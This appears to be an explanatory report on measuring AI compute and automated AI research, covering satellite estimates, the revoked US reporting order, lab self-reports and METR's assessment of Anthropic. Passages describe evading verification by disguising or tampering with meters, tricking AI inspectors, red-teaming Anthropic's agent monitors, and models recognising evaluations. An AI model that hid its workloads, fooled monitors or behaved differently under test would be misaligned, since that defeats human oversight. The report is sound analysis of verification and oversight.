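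Power and satellite data show where the chips are. Epoch AI finds large data centres through news reports, permits and images of newly cleared land, then examines their cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the number and size of the fans outside show roughly how much power the machines inside can draw. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. Epoch AI's model estimated the towers' capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

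The analysts then use the power figure to estimate the number of chips. A Blackwell chip in a common type of server needs about 2,090 watts, including its share of the other computing equipment, so 100 megawatts could run about 48,000 of them, equivalent to roughly 120,000 H100s. If they do not know which chips a site contains, they infer the type from what its owner was buying at the time.

Epoch AI calculates that 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors can be much larger when analysts misidentify equipment. For one building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch's model produced an implausible 1.5 gigawatts because analysts had mistaken one type of cooler for another. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside. Epoch's database also misses many smaller sites. On 3 December 2026, it covered an estimated 46% of the world's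 AI compute (range 30% to 79%).

An image of a roof also doesn't show who is using the computers underneath. Epoch AI's entry for that site, *Google Omaha*, names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative. Satellites are better at giving early warning. The biggest sites take up to two years to go from empty land to working computers, and even free, low-resolution images show the land being cleared. The warning is valuable because the sites are growing so fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the compute at the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

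### The American reporting rule

For a little over a year, the United States required companies to report some of these figures. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industries that support national defence. The order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The developer had to report its training plans, who held the finished model's parameters, how it protected them, and how the model had performed in safety tests.

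The order also required owners of large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations and computing power. As printed in the Federal Register (2023), it defined a large cluster as machines in a single data centre, with fast connections between them and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. About 50,000 H100s would reach that at their 8-bit speed. Under a third provision, the Commerce Department had to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have the same duty.

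In January 2024 the Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified, and in September it proposed a permanent system. Under the plan in the Federal Register (2024), a company would email the department every quarter if it had crossed a threshold or planned to do so within six months. The department would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. Officials expected between zero and 15 companies to qualify, and estimated that the paperwork would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. Few, if any, models then in use had reached the threshold for models.

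The questions would have been more useful for measuring progress than the thresholds. The plan listed topics the questions had to cover, mostly security and safety testing, but allowed the department to ask about others. Officials could perhaps have asked how much of the companies' research was being done by AI systems. The companies might have objected that this had little to do with defence supplies, but the system never started, so the point was never settled.

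President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). A second order directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any actions they had taken under the first that conflicted with the new policy (Federal Register, 2025). The Commerce Department never finalised its rule. Several later statutes still use compute thresholds, mainly to decide which developers have safety duties.

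### Where the count goes wrong

The old thresholds are small compared with the compute that companies now have. At 40% utilisation, the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could together perform 10^26 operations in about 20 hours. The largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has more than 20 times the capacity that the order used to define a large cluster. A government could raise its thresholds to keep up, but models also need less compute every year to reach a given ability. IFP thinks training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations to reach one year would take 10^25 the next. A fixed threshold would therefore cover the first company to develop a dangerous ability, but not those that developed it later with less compute.

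A company can also save compute by training its model on the answers of another company's better model, a practice called distillation. The other company has already done most of the computation, so the number of operations reported for the new model would make it look much less capable than it is.

The compute used in reinforcement learning is hard to count. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, and the process strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, at about two operations per parameter per token, and the model may learn from only some of them. The formula *C* = 6*ND* assumes a fixed set of data, but here the amount of data depends on how many attempts the company decides to make. The Commerce Department's plan included reinforcement learning in its definition of training but did not specify whether discarded attempts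 would count. IFP adds that people outside the companies poorly understand how this kind of training affects capability.

A threshold for individual training runs also misses small experiments. A thousand experiments of 10^23 operations each add up to 10^26, but none would cross the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than to the final training runs of the models it released. Reports on large runs alone would therefore have missed most of the activity that determines how fast a laboratory is progressing.

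They would also leave out the compute used to run finished models. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and inference, while at Anthropic research and training took the larger part. If a company put a million copies of a finished model to work as researchers, its total training operations would not rise until those copies started to train something. This gap is serious because forecasts of runaway progress depend on that kind of work.

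The 2023 order counted a cluster only if the machines were in a single data centre, so a company could have avoided it by splitting its chips between two connected sites, each just below the threshold. The Commerce Department's plan dropped the single-site condition and required only that the machines have fast enough connections between them. This is harder to check from overhead images. Epoch AI, for example, groups buildings up to about ten kilometres apart into one data centre, but says they may not share a network.

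These problems make compute a poor measure of capability, though it is still a good measure of how much research a company can do. A government could fix some of them by asking each quarter for a laboratory's total compute, across all sites and uses, and for its largest individual runs. It would still have to find out how the company divided the total among those uses.

### What the chips were doing

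Workload classification means working out what kind of job a computer is doing from outward signs such as its power use or temperature. During a large training run, thousands of chips work in step and then pause to exchange results, so the whole building's power use rises and falls in large, regular swings. Chips that answer users' requests tend to use less power, and use it more evenly. A government could tell the two apart with a simple meter on the supply line, without reading any of the company's data. According to IFP, early evidence suggests that such classification may be trivial if nobody is trying to hide anything.

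A company that wanted to hide its training could make its power use look more like inference, or tamper with the meter. Sealed enclosures would make tampering harder, and disguising the work would probably waste some compute. IFP calls it an open question whether the method would still work against a determined operator, so the prizes it suggests for workload classification would go only to methods that resist tampering.

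Even with an honest company, classification can't separate a model writing code for a paying customer from one writing code for the laboratory's own researchers, because both do the same arithmetic and use the same power. This matters because growth in internal use is one of the best signs that AI is taking over the research. Reinforcement learning makes classification harder still because it mixes the computing patterns of training a model and running one. To find out who a job was for, a government would need the laboratory's scheduling records. The cloud company's records might be enough instead if the laboratory rents its chips and serves customers on separate machines.

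According to IFP, some rules may be impossible to verify even in principle, such as an agreement that allowed reinforcement learning only if its purpose was to make models safer. The chips would perform the same operations whether the company wanted a safer model or a more capable one.

### Laboratories abroad

The American government can threaten legal action against a California company that lies in a report, and IFP thinks that domestic enforcement may not need new technology. Chinese laboratories are outside the reach of such threats, so the government has to monitor them from a distance, usually with less evidence.

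Public sources already provide a rough picture. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company statements and what is known about Huawei's chips to estimate that the company's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents and has 170 megawatts of computing power. Its compute is about 7% of Colossus 2's. Analysts can also set an upper limit on Chinese AI chip production by tracking the supply of a special kind of fast memory that the chips need and that is scarce. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028 even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory.

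Counting the chips made in Chinese factories would greatly underestimate the compute that Chinese laboratories can use. IFP estimates that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI compute as China, but that the United States has only about ten times as much available. The gap in available compute is smaller because Chinese companies buy some American chips legally, smuggle others and rent more from cloud companies abroad. The White House has asserted that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model when IFP was writing, on advanced Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand. Satellite images of China would not have revealed that run. The cloud reports that the 2023 order called for might have, but only if the service belonged to an American company or one of its resellers.

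IFP therefore wants American intelligence agencies to find out where foreign competitors keep large amounts of compute and what they use it for, much as the agencies already track nuclear material. The agencies would combine satellite and infrared images with chip-supply records, intercepted communications and human sources. Their targets would include Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, leading researchers and chip companies. The think tank also proposes that analysts from several agencies work in one organisation and share raw intelligence, so that they could warn senior officials when Chinese AI development posed an imminent risk.

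Unlike every other method here, spying doesn't need the laboratory's consent. It may also reveal what a training run is for, which counting chips can't do. But the evidence will be patchy, and officials may be unable to publish it or show it to another government. That would be a problem if two countries agreed to limit automated research, because each would want proof it could check for itself.

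Hardware verification aims to provide such proof without exposing a company's secrets. Besides power meters, IFP describes three main approaches. In the first, the chip itself would produce a secure statement about what it had been running. Modern AI chips can already report some properties of their code, but chipmakers would have to improve this function a great deal.

Another approach is to repeat a small random sample of the work on trusted machines and see whether the results match. A trusted AI system could instead read the company's confidential records, report only whether it had found a violation, and then wipe its memory. The company might find a way to trick the AI inspector, and IFP expects a constant contest between the two sides. IFP would rather combine several methods and see whether they agree.

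Mathematical proofs offer stronger guarantees. A "zero-knowledge" proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing anything else about either, but it still requires far too much extra computation for large models. Prizes may help speed up these proofs. An earlier industry competition paid out more than $4 million for faster methods of this kind and produced average gains of 2.3 to 11.3 times, depending on the category.

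None of these technologies is mature, and most of the promising ones have no working prototype yet. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by the Commerce Department's testing centre (then CAISI, now CAISSI) and industry. The consortium would decide what governments and companies need to verify and by when, pay technical teams, and coordinate a pilot data centre in which every part could be checked.

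The consortium's first practical task would be to arrange shared testbeds, with hardware from AI and cloud companies, where researchers could build verification devices and try to break them. Most university groups cannot afford such hardware, since one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million. An ideal cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, far less than a frontier laboratory spends on compute.

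The most original part of the plan is a contest in which several teams would win prizes for breaking a mock agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. Each team would receive a small cluster and sign agreements, for example to run models but not to train them. The teams could include AI companies and national AI institutes. IFP admits that the contest could not match a powerful state's real attempts to cheat. It also recognises that American involvement might make other governments trust the technology less, but considers speed more important.

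Governments can already use satellite surveys, chip accounting and legally enforced reports, and could probably use power meters to classify a cooperative company's computing work. Tamper-proof meters, large-scale spot checks, AI inspectors and proofs efficient enough to use all need more development. IFP expects that governments wanting a reliable international agreement today would have to fall back on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres.

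## What laboratories report about their own speed

Compute records show how much research a laboratory could be doing, but a government needs the laboratory's own measurements to learn how fast the research is going and how much of it AI does. Until the autumn of 2026, these measurements were mostly test scores, staff polls and counts of code. Then three companies released more revealing figures within about ten weeks. Anthropic estimated how much of its research Claude leads, Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not noticeably sped up, and OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text. Each company measured something different, so nobody can use these figures to rank them by speed.

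### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on 17 September 2026, days after Dario Amodei had called on the leading companies to slow down together. Its figures cover how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how compute is allocated. Anthropic calls its measure of AI's share of the research the R&D Automation Index.

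According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Anthropic began building the index by collecting about 15,000 of its researchers' model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out these tasks and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned automation levels.

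The levels come from a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 to AL5, like the scale for self-driving cars. At AL0 a person works without AI, and at AL1 and AL2 the AI assists. At AL3 the AI collaborates with a person. At AL4 it leads, doing most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it works alone.

Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

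That is a very fast rise, but part of the speed may come from the cut-off. At least 64% of the work was at AL3, one level below the cut-off. If much of that work was already close to AL4 in the spring, a fairly small improvement in Claude could have moved a lot of it over the cut-off at once. A slightly more generous judge who rated a tenth of the AL3 work one level higher would also have raised the headline figure to over 32%. Monthly figures for the share of work at each level would show whether all the research was becoming more automated or one large group of tasks had passed the cut-off.

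How the categories are weighted also matters. Choosing the next model's design might take three people one week, while fixing broken software takes hundreds of hours. An index that weights tasks by hours could rise steeply even if people still made every important choice.

Any fixed list of tasks also goes out of date. If staff move to new kinds of work as Claude takes over the old ones, an index based on July's list will keep rising even when people still do as much of the research as before.

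The most awkward feature of the index is that Claude rates its own work. Even honest ratings could be distorted, because session records contain everything the agent did but very little of what the researcher thought about outside the session. A newer model acting as judge may also apply the scale differently, which would change the index even if the work had not changed.

Anthropic also used Claude to judge the success of programming sessions in *When AI builds itself*. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, Claude models suggested the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. Anthropic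 acknowledges that the comparison with researchers is not like for like, since it picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

One of the essay's tests is scored without human judgment, by timing how fast code runs. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it faster while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anyone with the code and the model could repeat this test, but it covers a small and unusually well-defined part of research.

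### Agents and safety compute

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

Software does most of the monitoring of Anthropic's AI agents. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a summary for Korean developers, reports that about 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and that monitors covered all agent activity. One monitor checks actions before the agents carry them out. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. Another system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer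 examination, and roughly 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

Full coverage means that a monitor processed every action, but it may not have recognised the harmful ones. Park says that to verify the figures, outsiders would need to know the detection rate for known misbehaviour and would need independent testers to try to get past the monitors.

The compute figures cover one week, 13 to 20 July 2026. Safety research used 6% of the compute for all AI research and development, and 12% of the compute for AI-led research and development. According to IT之家, Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so the share is a poor guide to the company's overall safety effort.

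A week is also too short a period for measuring safety research's share of compute. Suppose safety research uses 6 units of compute out of 100 while a large training run is under way. If the run ends and the total falls to 60, the share rises from 6% to 10% even though the safety work hasn't changed. Anthropic defends compute as a metric by calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). That is true of total compute, but the split between safety and other research depends on how the company labels each job, and satellites and power meters can't check the labels.

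### Why the share of code is not a speed

The best-known figures about automation measure the share of code that AI writes. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026 and over 90% in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which draws on the company's securities filing. At Google, AI's share of new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and has since reached 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

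These percentages don't measure how much time AI saves. AI could write 90% of the code without speeding up the work if engineers spent as long instructing it and checking its output as they used to spend typing. METR's early 2025 trial, in which AI slowed experienced programmers down, shows that this can happen.

Code per engineer is closer to a speed, but it can rise faster than productivity. The typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Infobae puts the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level. If both figures use the same definition, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, and nobody at Anthropic has suggested that research sped up that much. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed in 2025 that even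 if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value.

Even a real gain in coding speeds up only part of the work. Suppose coding takes 40% of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times faster, while everything else goes on as before. By Amdahl's law, the whole goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.6 + 0.4/10} = \frac{1}{0.64} \approx 1.6$$

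If the AI wrote code instantly, the team's overall speedup would be 1/0.6, or about 1.7 times. A team that already codes ten times faster therefore has little more to gain from faster coding. Its speed depends on the other 60% of the work, which consists of thinking of experiments, waiting for chips to run them, and reviewing the results.

Some of that other work may grow. If review took 10% of the team's time at first and doubles because there is more code to read, this other work rises from 60% to 70% of the original total, and the speed-up drops to 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, and that the company describes this as an example of Amdahl's law.

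In Anthropic's March poll, the median researcher reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The company suspects the true figure was somewhat lower, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a critique of an earlier Anthropic risk report, stresses how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Higher staff output does not necessarily speed up AI progress by the same amount, and experts disagree widely about how the two are related. Anthropic estimated that AI would have to help its staff roughly ten times as much as it did to double the pace of overall progress.

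Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* disputes that estimate. Its author guesses that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast, and he reads a model by the AI Futures Project as implying that they would need to work about eight times as fast. By Anthropic's estimate, a fourfold productivity gain would leave the company far short of doubling its pace of progress, whereas by Redwood's it would come close. Counting code cannot resolve this disagreement, which is about how much progress depends on labour and how much on compute.

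Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company told investors in its filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks it already has. METR's outside assessment put Anthropic's pace at roughly twice the earlier one, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, so Anthropic could be well above or well below its threshold.

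### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October Google DeepMind, by contrast, saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. The laboratory based this conclusion on an internal capability index, which had risen at a steady rate.

A capability index combines results from many tests into one score, so an analyst can still follow progress after models reach the top marks on older tests. It is better evidence of speed than any count of code because it measures what the company ultimately cares about. But a steady rise in the score doesn't guarantee steady progress, because how fast the score rises depends on how the index's makers built the scale. A step from 140 to 145 may represent much more research than a step from 100 to 105, or much less.

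Gemini 4 Argon, a recent model, scored above the trend. Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. Both are plausible, but the company should have to show how it ruled out AI assistance. If AI agents helped engineers use the extra chips better, some of the gain that Google attributes to compute came from AI.

Google also reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them. AI could still have written most of the code, because a model can write every line of a change that an engineer planned. The figure also doesn't show that Google is less automated than Anthropic, because the two companies could classify the same change differently. If an engineer gives an agent a one-sentence instruction and checks the result, the engineer has steered the change, so Google could count it among the 88%. Anthropic could count the same change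 as AI-led, since a person still supervises at AL4.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI helping to build its successors, a much looser use of the term than Anthropic's.

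Under that definition, both statements could be true. AI may now produce much of each year's improvement without increasing the total, because the remaining problems are harder and people alone would have slowed down. The laboratory's work may also have changed between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on repeated measurements, while the interview is an executive's impression. But to find out which explanation is right, a government would need the index scores from before and after October, and a list of the improvements behind the newest models showing where AI contributed.

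### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI's figures describe the models themselves, though only one stage of their training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Its loss shows how badly it does this on text it has not seen before. To calculate it, the tester takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

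$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i*. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and at three quarters its loss would be 0.29. Researchers often use perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power *L*. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

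On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same set of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after that by about 0.156 a year, which is 7.1 times as fast. With natural logarithms, that means perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as companies add compute, would suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction takes more compute than the last.

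The sevenfold ratio is large partly because the earlier decline was so slow. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, offers a mundane explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. The company could then have made several larger training runs in quick succession with compute it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had similarly described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together.

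The next few models should help decide between these explanations. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the decline will slow when the backlog runs out. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the decline should stay steep or get steeper. Officials wouldn't have to wait if they knew how much compute each model used, because they could then separate the improvement due to larger training runs from the improvement due to better methods.

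A faster fall in loss doesn't translate directly into a faster rise in ability, because loss leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

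The same thing happened on a larger scale between 2023 and late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's chart. A government that had followed only this measure would have thought the company was barely progressing during the period when it learned to build models that reason step by step.

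Loss is also an average over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict. In a computer program, a model can usually guess the closing bracket or the rest of a variable's name, while the one line that makes the program work may contain only a few tokens. A small change in average loss could therefore accompany a large change in what the model can do, or no useful change at all. Nobody has a reliable way to convert changes in loss into changes in ability. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

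Loss per token is hard to compare across models because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. A model that divides the passage into 250 tokens has a loss per token of 0.4, while one that divides it into 200 longer tokens has a loss per token of 0.5 and looks worse. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove the problem.

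OpenAI also admits that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely. An inspector would also want to know who wrote the test code and when. If OpenAI's models wrote some of it, later models trained on similar output might predict it better without being much better at anything else.

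Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Pachocki had proposed that companies agree on levels of loss that none would pass until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. By Lorica's account, Anthropic fears that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could spend the wait finding better ways to train. These are strong objections to a limit on loss alone but much weaker objections to reporting it, since an official who sees loss level off while capability scores keep rising learns where the progress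 is coming from.

### Making the figures checkable

Companies would need to agree on definitions before anyone could compare their figures. For the automation index, they would have to settle what counts as a task, how to weight it, and whether a one-sentence instruction from an engineer makes a change human-led. The definitions will need revising as the work changes. When people start buying different things, statisticians who track consumer prices price the old and new baskets for the same month and join the two series. A laboratory could likewise rate its old and new task lists for the same month, so that a change in the list isn't mistaken for a change in automation.

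Checking these figures requires the underlying data. For the compute split, Park suggests that companies publish their category definitions with the results, and that someone rerun the classifier on a random sample of jobs. Anyone checking the loss record would need the test code or a secure way to run models on it. Companies will resist making much of this public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. A government agency with a legal duty of secrecy could reasonably ask to see more than the public does.

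A company should not use the product under assessment as the rater. Park lists a check on Anthropic's judge by a third party or by another company's model. People outside the company could also rate a few hundred tasks without seeing Claude's answers, and the company could publish how often their ratings differed from Claude's. Whenever the company introduces a new judge, it should have the old and new judges rate the same tasks for a while. These steps would be inexpensive for a company that runs 30,000 agents at once.

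At present each company also chooses when to report. Anthropic published during its chief executive's campaign for a slowdown and shortly before a securities filing, and its compute figures come from a single week it selected. OpenAI released several years of loss data in one post. Pachocki acknowledged that the data helped competitors see where the company stood, which is a good reason to expect it not to publish when its results are less flattering. Reports on fixed dates would reveal slow periods as well as fast ones. For measures that cover only a sample of the work, officials could choose the week at random after it had passed, so that a laboratory could not move its safety experiments into the week it expected to report.

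## Outside assessors with access to a laboratory

When a company measures its own speed, it chooses the definitions, the judge and the publication date. An outside assessor can check those choices if the laboratory gives it access. Such an assessor is an organisation, independent of the laboratory, that examines the laboratory's models, records or practices. The most detailed example so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which METR published on 5 November 2026 after eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data.

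### What each kind of access can show

What an assessor can find out about progress depends on what the laboratory opens to it.

| Access | What the assessor can do | What this can show about progress |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | Test a product that anyone can buy | How fast released models are improving |
| Unreleased model | Run the same tests on what staff use | How far the laboratory is ahead of its own products |
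| Internal documents and data | Read test scores, compute records, staff numbers and risk reports | Whether progress has sped up, and which inputs grew at the same time |
| Staff interviews | Ask people how they work and what the numbers mean | Why progress sped up, and what still holds it back |
| Live systems | Watch or attack agents and monitors as they run | Whether the work happens as the records describe |

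Tests on a public model are cheap and repeatable, but they reveal nothing about what the laboratory has built since. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This access included the raw chains of thought, the unedited text in which a model reasons before it answers. Even with such access, test results are becoming less reliable because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

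Assessors can find mistakes as well as trends in a laboratory's documents. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". Anthropic argued in the report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed, but only because other evidence, including its own tests of the model, supported this conclusion. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

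Assessors who rely on documents see only what the company wrote down and handed over. With live access, they can also test the company's systems themselves. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, a METR employee, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools.

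An assessor can have some deeper kinds of access to a laboratory but lack a shallower one. For its November assessment, METR had documents and interviews but neither asked for nor received the chance to try Anthropic's unreleased models, so it relied on the scores Anthropic had recorded for them. A government could reduce this dependence with little effort by having the assessor rerun a few of the tests.

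### How METR estimated the acceleration

METR assessed how fast Anthropic was improving its models from 12 August to 29 October, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews and examined test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from METR's report that also lists measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but it gave METR more access than METR had expected.

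*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR learned the date on which most Anthropic employees could start using each model. These dates were especially useful because they let METR place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the ones it sold.

The main calculation uses a capability index, Anthropic's version of one that Epoch AI designed. METR compared how fast the score rose in two periods:

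$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year, March 2024 to October 2025}}$$

The estimate was 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in about one year. Mowshowitz concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos brought a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. The newest internal models make that argument harder to defend, and they raised the estimate from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had given in an earlier document.

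The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. It covers the error in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how difficulty is distributed across the test tasks. Other reasonable assumptions gave the full range of 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The choice of baseline could also exaggerate the speed-up, because Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly for part of the time before October 2025. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 in the later one, a ratio of 1.9. If a slow stretch had pulled the earlier figure down from a more typical 13, the ratio to the typical pace would be only about 1.5.

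When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The lower estimate deserves more attention than it has received, because a government will usually care more about the whole frontier than about one company's recovery from a slow year.

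After weighing the index along with everything else it had seen, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as in the earlier period. METR said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. The estimate applies only to tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result.

### What caused it

METR confidently ruled out the explanation that Anthropic had simply begun to add training compute faster. It thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. If the pace had doubled, for example, this would mean that it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed with one another about the answer.

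The interviews show why the cause is hard to settle. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Another said that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Both could be right about their own part of the company. Hiring also makes the two causes harder to separate, because each new employee adds both their own work and that of another team of agents.

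Anthropic's staff also said on average, in informal emoji polls on Slack, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which seems right given how badly programmers judged their own speed in its 2025 trial.

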